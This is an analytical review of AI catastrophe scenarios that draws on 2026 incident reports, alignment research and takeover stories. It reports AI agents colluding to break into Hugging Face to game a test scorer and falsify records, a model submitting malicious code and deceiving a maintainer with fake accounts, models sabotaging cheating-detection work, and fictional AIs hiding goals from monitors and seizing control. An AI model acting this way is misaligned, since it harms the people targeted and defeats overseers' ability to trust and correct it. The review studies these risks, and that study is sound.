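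Nobody has shown that training reliably gives an AI system a stable long-term goal, that a system with such a goal would pursue it consistently enough to seek power, or that seeking power over people would serve the system better than doing what they ask. The theorems can't settle these questions because they assume an agent that already has a goal and pursues it perfectly. Only evidence about real systems can, and two incidents in the summer of 2026 provided some.

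### What moved the agents in two real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises for six days. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another.

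About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of an oversight. They looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, which led to the break-in. The agents hoped to find records that would reveal how the scorer worked, and METR considers this a more important motive than stealing answers. They also spent great effort on getting around one of the scorer's checks, not realizing that OpenAI had never switched it on.

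The agents' reasoning shows no sign of a grudge against Hugging Face. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would be useful to the others and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been on the shared message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in quickly. Some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments for the benefit of the group. At least 20% showed clear interest in falsifying their own records, but in the cases that METR saw, the stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not people.

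This investigation supports only limited conclusions. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and they couldn't question the main model themselves. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what causes its actions.

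The incident is some evidence for instrumental convergence, though less decisive than it may seem. The agents acquired passwords, access and control over shared systems as a means to another goal, but that goal was to pass a test, and METR reports no plan to keep control of anything permanently. Training may have made these models extremely persistent, so that they kept trying whatever might raise a score, and this simpler explanation fits the facts about as well. Arepo is among those who object to explaining the attack by instrumental convergence.

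The second incident came to light on 28 July, when security staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge with several models. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the model's safeguards against hacking. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm.

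Mythos 5 may have failed to realise that the maintainer was real, since its reasoning often described the people it targeted as part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by replaying the scenario in a safe simulation. The model frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but milder problems.

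Much of the behaviour is therefore hard to explain as an honest mistake. Nothing in the results suggests that Mythos 5 had anything against the maintainer, who was just the person able to accept the code. But the model acted even though it could identify the harm when asked about it. Under the test for malice, this is at least disregard for a foreseen harm. The fake accounts go beyond disregard, because deceiving the maintainer was the means of getting the code accepted.

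### Learning to please the grader

In both incidents the models were trying to pass a test, and training may make passing tests a goal in itself. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*, which means the system aims for whatever will earn a high score from its grader, even if its users or developers want something else. It is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what users want, and in those cases a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a helpful assistant.

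In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model follows its grader's preferences or those of its users or developers when it believes they conflict. They took several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points during one training run, and taught each one that its grader preferred one kind of behaviour and its users or developers preferred another. The later versions sided with the grader more often.

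This is direct evidence that ordinary training can strengthen a goal nobody intended, which earlier writers could only argue for. It comes from a single run of one model without safety training, so it is weak evidence of how common reward-seeking is in released products. A preference for the grader is not a long-term plan for power, but it closely resembles one of the goals that Cotra imagined for Alex. It requires no ill will, just as a student can cheat in an exam without disliking the examiner.

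### When something like malice appears by itself

The case so far suggests that AI systems may do harm without hostility. Some experiments complicate this, because the systems in them became hostile without being trained to.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The examples contained no hostile remarks. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, and others included dangerous advice.

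As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy did not become hostile, so the hostility seems to have depended on the implied betrayal of a user who didn't know about the flaws. One plausible explanation is that a language model has learned from human writing what sort of character would betray someone this way, and that the training pushed it towards playing that character in general.

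MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in conditions closer to normal AI development (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, November 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with fictional criminals and pretended to be better aligned than it was. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

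After standard safety training, the model behaved well in tests that resembled ordinary chats but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there worked better. It went on cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear. As with the computer security class, the same action had much less effect on the model's general conduct once it no longer implied bad faith.

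Neither experiment shows that a model feels hatred, but that hardly matters for predicting what it will do. A system that consistently acted as if it hated humanity would be just as dangerous as one that did. These models did not act that consistently. Most of GPT-4o's answers after its extra training were still harmless, and making a hostile remark in one answer out of five is far from carrying out a long-term plan. But Pinker's argument that nobody would build a machine with a will to dominate now needs a qualification, because developers can accidentally produce something like one while training a model to do something else.

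### What a takeover still needs

An AI takeover could therefore involve ill will but does not require it. Harmful intent is much harder to leave out. In the threat model that the DeepMind reviewers all found plausible, a system with an unintended goal hides its aims from its overseers. If it had the same goal but never deceived anyone, stopped when told to and accepted retraining, the developers would sooner or later discover the goal and correct it, and the rest of the scenario would not follow. Many people would object to losing control, so a system that takes control deliberately has to mislead them, coerce them or disable their means of resisting, whether or not it kills anyone.

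An AI may not need to consciously decide to harm people, because a learned habit of treating them as obstacles would lead to the same actions. Mythos 5 attacked while able to identify the harm, which is a small example of how such a habit might look. Under the test for malice, the deliberate takeover scenario therefore survives with a weaker assumption, that the AI has harmful intent or something that works like it and acts on it persistently enough to defeat the people who try to correct it. So far, the only evidence for this is behaviour that lasted a few days at most, in systems that were trying to pass a test.

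## Which scenarios need a person who means harm?

In the takeover scenarios, an AI deceives or coerces people to reach a goal of its own. In mass-casualty misuse and AI-assisted coups, the AI does what its user asks, and the danger comes from what the user wants. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, fear that a single motivated person with AI could do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money.

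### From intention to attack

Biological attacks are the usual example, because a disease can spread far beyond the place where somebody releases it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe such an attack as a chain of steps. The attacker chooses a weapon and a target, obtains materials and equipment, produces the agent, prepares it for use and releases it, while avoiding both injury and arrest. If p₁ to pₙ are the chances of completing each step once the earlier ones have worked, the chance of completing them all is

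P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Doubling one of these chances doubles P, but if any of them stays close to zero, so does P. AI can raise the chances at steps that depend mainly on knowledge, such as planning, design and working out why an experiment failed, but a chatbot can't supply equipment, a place to work or hands-on experience.

The chain also requires someone who wants to attack. Chin treats an AI model's biological abilities as a hazard rather than a harm in themselves, because the same abilities help medical researchers. If everyone who used the model wanted to make vaccines, nobody would choose a target or release a weapon. A dangerous microbe might still escape from a laboratory, but that scenario would depend on an accident.

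### How much does AI help a beginner?

Researchers use *uplift* to mean what people can do with AI beyond what they could do with ordinary internet access. Beginners get a lot of uplift on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They did better with AI on every set of tasks except one that required long written answers about virology.

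The results in a real laboratory were very different. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, with some safety filters switched off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference of one person.

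AI did help people get further before they failed. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Across all the tasks combined, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced success or more than doubled it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Unlike a real attacker, the participants also didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory.

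Experts had expected much more. Forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the internet group. They had some reason to expect this, because OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as one of the trial's organisers recalls in a post for METR (2026).

One explanation for the disappointing result is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people gain through practice and can't easily learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' AI conversations and notebooks and found another cause, which was that the AI models had often given wrong advice.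 At one stage of the work, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Only 29 of them had used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest kind of biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, inexperience was never a strong protection. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which many people had thought hard to learn without a teacher. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, which supports the other side.

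The newest large study of beginners, from July 2026, tested planning instead of laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights recruited 527 people with limited scientific training to write attack plans in the role of a fictional attacker. About 140 worked on biology. Some had only a search engine, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and others wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

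To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, in both new and revised plans. No measure of the biological plans met that standard. The AI gave material help with radiological weapons, but its developers corrected this before wider release. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are only expert guesses about what would have happened. The fictional biological attacker had $7,500 and aimed for at least 100 casualties, so we can learn little from the study about a well-funded group that wants to start a pandemic.

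A more recent trial does not settle the matter either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a test of whether its Beam model gave beginners more help with a biological plan than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did. The trial was small and involved no laboratory work. It also compared one AI with another, so it can't show how much either model adds to an internet search.

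People with basic university training in biology may be more worrying users than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that they may benefit more because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The published trials have mostly left them out.

Safeguards are another obstacle for an attacker. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested OpenAI's newest flagship model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) and found it highly capable in biology but not clearly a leap beyond earlier models. An early version with its outer filters off rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all, and the versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout. Refusals protect much less when people can download a model and retrain it to comply.

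So nobody has shown that AI can enable a beginner to build a working biological weapon. But the only large laboratory trial used models from the summer of 2025, and its result is a poor guide to what a trained person could do with the models of late 2026.

### Why a coup would no longer need soldiers

An AI-assisted coup involves a different kind of user, who wants to control a state and may already hold high office. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how AI could help such a person.

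Today even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. Someone plotting a coup must persuade enough soldiers to join, which rarely works in established democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. A soldier who doubts that others will join has a strong reason to stay out.

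If machines do the fighting, the plotter doesn't have to persuade soldiers to take part. The whole army needn't consist of machines, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening. Once the plotter is in power, strikes and civil disobedience are also much less effective if AI can do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even use AI to replace the supporters who helped with the coup.

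The plotter could get this kind of force in three ways. The most direct is to make AI systems openly loyal to a leader. Forethought imagines a military that buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power, while the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first, so the robots sometimes obey an illegal order. A better rule would be hard to write, because the authorities may disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis, and commanders may not want weapons that judge orders for themselves.

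AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced its researchers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the boss. That generation does the same to its successors, until a military buys systems with the hidden loyalty. By then, outside inspectors might lack AI good enough to detect it.

Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Forethought concedes that in 2025 it would have been very hard to build a secret loyalty into a major AI system unnoticed, partly because many people would have had to work on it. AI that does the research itself would remove the need for those people.

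The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons, spread propaganda or break into military computers. Even if the army had not adopted AI, they could succeed by secretly building a force of their own. But they would need much better AI than everyone else, because opponents with similar systems could keep them in check.

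Forethought combines all three routes in a story about Nathan Reeves, the fictional head of a US government AI project. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, so he has those systems build a secret loyalty into every later model, including the ones that run the army's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

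Reeves hates nobody and may believe he is preventing a war, but he deceives his own government and then uses force against it. The story doesn't require misalignment or an accident, because his AI systems do what he wants and the decisive steps are all deliberate.

A coup also doesn't require superintelligence. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, but the open-loyalty route could work with less capable AI. A robot that surrounds a parliament building needs roughly the skills of a soldier, and the leader already has the authority of office. The open-loyalty route does require governments to hand over a large part of their armed forces to machines. They could avoid the danger by buying military AI from several suppliers and never letting one person command enough of it to stage a coup, as Forethought recommends, although a determined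 leader might remove these limits first.

It is less clear that a coup would be a catastrophe for humanity as a whole. A dictatorship in one country, however cruel, would not permanently disempower humanity. Forethought further claims that rapid progress in AI could give the leading country such an advantage that whoever seized power there could go on to control the rest of the world, and that AI systems could keep pursuing the ruler's goals indefinitely, so the regime might never end. Both claims are harder to believe than the coup itself. Other nuclear powers would have strong reasons to resist, and overcoming them would take a far greater technological lead than seizing one capital would.

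### Are people the real danger?

Franzen (2026), a technology journalist, argues in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that the danger comes from human beings. He thinks an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that if it did attack, people could fight back with other AIs on their side. He is much more worried about people who use AI to oppress and kill one another.

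Franzen has good reason to worry about people, since history is full of tyrants and mass murderers. His reassurance about machines is weaker because, as Bostrom pointed out, intelligence doesn't bring kindness. Friendly AIs would help a lot, but only if people could tell which ones were friendly.

Rogue machines also matter, because human misuse of AI can lead to them. Forethought points out that somebody might stage a coup with AI systems that only appear to be loyal. The coup could succeed at first, but the systems could then seize power for themselves. The plotter would have made this easier by arming the systems and getting rid of the soldiers and officials who might have stopped them. Grey and Segerie add that misuse can cause misalignment if somebody corrupts a model's training.

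Some precautions help against both dangers. An inspector who looks for hidden goals in a model might find a secret loyalty to its maker or a goal that nobody intended. Other precautions reduce one danger but increase another. Letting fewer people use the best models can help keep terrorists from misusing them, but it can also leave a handful of executives and officials with exclusive access, which could make a coup more likely. For that reason, Forethought wants developers to share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups.

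### How many people would want everyone dead?

Very few people would welcome human extinction. How much this protects us depends on how hard extinction is to bring about. Let N be the number of people in the world, w the share of them who would try to kill everyone, and s the chance that any one of them succeeds. The expected number of successes is

N × w × s.

Suppose w, the share of people who would try to cause a catastrophe, is one in 100 million, or about 80 of the world's 8 billion people. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, the expected number of successes is 0.00008. If AI raises that chance to one in a hundred, the expected number becomes 0.8. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true value of w, but the example shows that the rarity of such people protects everyone else well only while the task remains extremely difficult.

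The formula also treats w and s as unrelated, but more people might try something that looked achievable. Long training may have kept some violent people from acquiring dangerous skills, because it demands patience and puts them among colleagues who might notice something wrong. If AI can replace much of that training, it also weakens this protection.

Someone could cause human extinction without wanting to. An attacker who intends to kill thousands might start a pandemic that nobody can stop, and Critch and Tsimerman would still count that as intentional. Some groups are willing to kill strangers on a large scale. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier tried to use biological weapons and failed. Its failure suggests that technical difficulty has sometimes protected people from groups that meant to kill them.

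In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely. That is reasonable if materials remain scarce, few people intend harm and other obstacles persist. Still, predictions about this trial had already been badly wrong, and a doubled risk of a pandemic would be serious.

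The rarity of people who mean harm is less reassuring for coups, because plenty of people want power. Those who reach high office are probably more ambitious than most. Only a few of them could attempt an AI-assisted coup, but those few would also decide what limits to place on AI.

### Ill will and harmful intent

Mass-casualty misuse can happen without ill will. A government might prepare a biological weapon to deter an enemy and then use it in a war it was losing. A gang might release one if nobody paid the ransom it demanded. Someone might even try to kill all humans to save other species, without hating anyone. The scenario still requires someone who intends harm, because otherwise nobody would carry out the attack, but that is a weaker assumption than malice.

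An AI-assisted coup requires harmful intent, at least in the sense that the plotters knowingly deceive or coerce people to take away their say in how they are governed. This doesn't require ill will. Plotters may believe that everyone will be better off under their rule, but they use force because they expect people to refuse. Without such intent, officials might still hand over so many decisions to AI that one leader ends up with nearly all the power, but that would be a form of gradual disempowerment rather than a coup.

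Of the nine scenarios, only misuse and coups require a person who means harm. Even a war can begin without anyone wanting it. Misuse and coups are in one respect easier to believe than a deliberate AI takeover, because people have often pursued harmful plans for months or years, while it is uncertain whether an AI system would.

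## How powerful would an AI have to be to take control?

Coup plotters usually start with an office, money and allies, but a misaligned AI would have to acquire its power while people could still switch it off. Gaining control that people can't take back is much harder than breaking into computers or causing a disaster. Pinker suspects that takeover stories hide this difficulty by making the machine all-powerful. Two of these stories are detailed enough to check for this.

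### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tell the more demanding story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They offer it as an illustration, because they don't think anyone can predict exactly how a much smarter opponent would win. A fictional company trains an AI called Sable, which ends up with goals of its own. At each step it needs different powers:

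1. Sable hides its intentions and keeps its goals through further training. It has to understand how the company trains and monitors it.
2. It copies itself onto computers that the company doesn't control, which takes expert hacking.
3. It gets money and finds people to do physical work for it, some of whom don't know whom they are working for. Human criminals already do this.
4. It holds back other AI projects, which might produce a rival. It needs both hacking skills and a good knowledge of AI research.
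5. It causes a pandemic that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment and on robots for labour. This takes expert biology and the use of a laboratory.
6. It makes itself far more intelligent, designs microscopic machines that build more of themselves, and uses them to convert the Earth to its own purposes. Nobody survives.

Human experts can do most of what the first four steps require, though no single person could do all of it. The hard part is doing everything for months without getting caught. Nobody has built anything like the microscopic machines, and designing ones that worked without years of trial and error would take something close to omnipotence. But by the time the machines appear, people already rely on AI for their medicine and much of their work. Sable might therefore be in control even without the machines, though the story would need another way to kill everyone.

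### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The extermination in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) happens in its "race" ending. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research and then design their own successors.

| Date | What happens | What the AI has to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 do OpenBrain's research at about 50 times human speed. Their goals are not the company's. | Outperform every human at AI research |
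| October 2027 | Researchers find signs of deception, but an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. | Keep the evidence against it inconclusive |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. | Give a successor the goals it chooses, and hide this from weaker AI monitors |
| December 2027 to mid-2028 | Officials come to depend on Agent-5, and OpenBrain releases it to the public. | Give better advice than any human, and lobby well |
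| 2028 | The US and China let their AIs plan new industrial zones, which by the end of the year make a million robots a month. | Design advanced robots and factories, and direct human builders |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor under cover of a peace treaty. | Bargain with a rival AI and deceive both governments |
| 2030 | The successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the rest. | Prepare an attack that nobody detects |

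Agent-5 is superintelligent for most of this story but not omnipotent. In December 2027 it could perhaps launch an open coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it works through existing politics instead. More than two years pass before the killing starts, and in that time people build most of what the AI needs.

The takeover in *AI 2027* doesn't depend on mind control. Kokotajlo and colleagues aren't sure that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country. They think the plot would still work if Agent-5, the scenario's AI, had only the political skill of an ordinary corporate lobbyist. According to the scenario's summary, getting the AI deployed everywhere is not very difficult, because people already want to do that. They want cheap labour, new medicines and a lead over China.

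Other parts of the plot do need superintelligence. Agent-4 has to work out how to give an AI a chosen set of goals, which its makers failed to do. Its successors have to design factories that are generations ahead of human ones and get them running within months. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their guesswork at this stage to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. That is candid, but it means the steps that rely most on the AI's superiority are the hardest for readers to check.

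### How far can intelligence go?

Pinker argues that the need to acquire knowledge limits any intelligence. In his September letter, which Alexander quotes, he describes any intelligent system as "a mechanism which is good at solving some problems but not others". It can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In the Popular Science piece he contrasts real minds with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle and calculates the whole future from them. A real mind has to investigate one subject at a time, and a faster computer doesn't make its experiments run any faster.

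In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially, so even very good observations help less with prediction than one might expect. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. An AI that planned a takeover years in advance couldn't calculate how everyone would react, so it would have to watch what people did and adjust its plan, as human plotters do.

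An AI would also face physical delays. Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent AI that has just designed a better chip to run on. To make the chip, it needs a factory, which requires enormous amounts of energy, materials from all over the world and specialised equipment. Obtaining all of that and putting it together takes time.

A formula that engineers call Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and suppose AI makes the thinking S times faster but leaves everything else as slow as before. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

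1 / ((1 − f) + f/S).

If thinking takes up half of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the project's speed. If thinking takes up nine tenths of the time and AI does it 50 times faster, the project goes about 8.5 times faster. *AI 2027* accounts for this limit. In March 2027, its fictional company has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at 30 times normal speed, but the company's research on better AI methods goes only four times faster.

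These limits prevent an AI from becoming unstoppable the moment somebody turns it on, but it could still win more slowly, because its human opponents also have to wait for experiments and factories. A laboratory that worked 8.5 times as fast as its rivals would be more than seven years ahead of them after one year, which could decide a contest over weapons.

Alexander's case needs only AI that is smarter than humans. He accepts that progress will eventually level off but sees no good reason for it to do so just below human level. He also points to Pinker's record. In 2022 both men joined a discussion of why GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after somebody added one to two. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, while Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could do the sum, and in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question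 about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander is right about the trend, and Pinker's forecasts have aged badly. But a mathematical proof needs no experiments, so we can infer little from success in mathematics about the limit that Pinker stresses. Knowing that an AI is smarter than humans also doesn't tell us how much smarter it would have to be to take control. A chess grandmaster will easily beat an amateur from the normal starting position, but may well lose when starting without a queen and both rooks. Humans start with control of the power stations, the factories and the armies. Alexander's premise leads to superintelligence, but to get from there to a takeover, we also need an account of how the AI would gain control of those things.

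### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky thinks AI might not need to be smarter than people to take control. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, he asks what would happen if AI systems about as capable as skilled humans coordinated against humanity, leaving aside why they would want to. He concludes that they might win because there would be so many of them.

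The reason is that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Computing power comes in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. If training takes T operations in total and one copy needs r operations per second, the same amount of computing could run

N = T / (r × 31.5 million)

copies for a year, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. Karnofsky took his figures from a report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ operations and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ per second. Dividing gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million copies running for a year. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

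The result depends heavily on the training figure, which was a guess about the 2030s. Leading AI companies rarely publish such figures for their newest models, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation exactly. *AI 2027* gives an estimate for GPT-4 and forecasts for later systems. The table combines these with Karnofsky's figure for running the AI.

| Training computation | Source of the figure | Copies for one year |
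|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ | *AI 2027*'s estimate for GPT-4 (2023) | about 6,000 |
| 10²⁷ | *AI 2027*'s forecast for the best public model of late 2025 | about 320,000 |
| 10²⁸ | *AI 2027*'s forecast for the next data centres | about 3.2 million |
| 10³⁰ | Karnofsky's assumption for about 2036 | about 320 million |

Two corrections raise these numbers. First, doing the same training in three months instead of a year would take four times as many chips, and the company could then use them to run four times as many copies at once, for as long as the chips lasted. Second, running a model may take less computation than Karnofsky assumed. As a rule of thumb, a language model needs about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token (a word fragment) it produces. A model that used a trillion parameters to produce ten tokens a second would need 2 × 10¹³ operations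 per second, a fifth of Karnofsky's figure. With both corrections, the chips used for 10²⁸ operations of training could run about 60 million copies at once.

Current hardware could therefore run a population of AIs between the size of a large army and that of a large country. The argument also requires each copy to be as capable as a skilled person, which running many copies doesn't ensure.

Having many copies helps an AI less than a simple comparison of populations suggests. In *AI 2027*, adding copies brings sharply diminishing returns because they share a limited supply of computing power for experiments. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a defender who learned to detect or trick one could probably do the same to all of them. But copies can work around the clock, and a skill that one version learns can go into every later copy.

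Karnofsky expects the copies to begin as ordinary workers. Companies run huge numbers of them because it is profitable, and the AIs behave well while they wait for an opportunity. People could still shut down the places where most of the servers are, so the AIs need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run computers safely. They might use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent it for them. Or they might falsify a company's records so that its data centre appeared to be doing normal work. From there they could earn money, build or take over weapons and recruit more people.

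It would be hard to hide a very large population in this way. Suppose a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations per second uses about a kilowatt, including cooling, which is roughly right for chips of the mid-2020s. On Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run a copy, each one uses about 100 watts. A headquarters of a million copies would need 100 megawatts, which its owners could pass off as an ordinary data centre. Three hundred million copies would need 30 gigawatts, most of the 38 gigawatts that *AI 2027* forecast for all the world's AI in 2026. A population large enough to rival humanity's could therefore exist only if people knowingly supplied its electricity.

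Limiting the number of copies might not remove the danger. If companies ran only a few human-level AIs, there would be plenty of spare computing power for sale. One escaped copy could rent some of it through human helpers, earn money and use it to keep adding copies. Karnofsky therefore worries about any AI that can break into enough servers to get started.

### Would other AIs protect people?

Critics often reply that an AI would face other AIs. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the race ending gives only one side extraordinary powers. If both sides had them, people could use their own AI to look for intrusions, check official claims and prepare defences, which would make secrecy much harder.

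Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a good reply to many horror stories about new weapons, but he thinks it doesn't help if the AIs on every side have goals that differ from their owners' and would rather cooperate with one another. Kokotajlo argues similarly in the discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that handing out more AIs adds no protection in the scenario's race ending, because nobody there ever learns how to make an AI loyal to its user.

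This reply is sound for that story, but it adds a strong assumption, because a balance of power fails only if most of the capable AIs are disloyal and can also agree on what to do. Models trained by different companies might have conflicting goals or report one another. In the Hugging Face attack, agents cooperated against their instructions, but they were closely related models at one company. A takeover by many AIs is more plausible if they are copies of a single model than if they come from ten competing companies.

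### What AI systems can do now

METR's *time horizon*, the best-known measure of AI ability on long tasks, is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, most of them in software. In March 2025 it was about an hour. They found it now doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a year of full-time human work, in about 22 months.

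The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could still make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

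The steps on this scale may also be unequal. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take them about 2. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. We can't assume that the next tenfold increase will be as easy as the last.

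Naam, whose remarks on chip factories Pinker quoted, raises a more direct objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). The paper compares these measurements with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their employees' real work with AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that *AI 2027* projected are more than 100 times as long as those inside the two companies. In one of Naam's comparisons, extrapolating from benchmarks gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's own figure of about 12 minutes.

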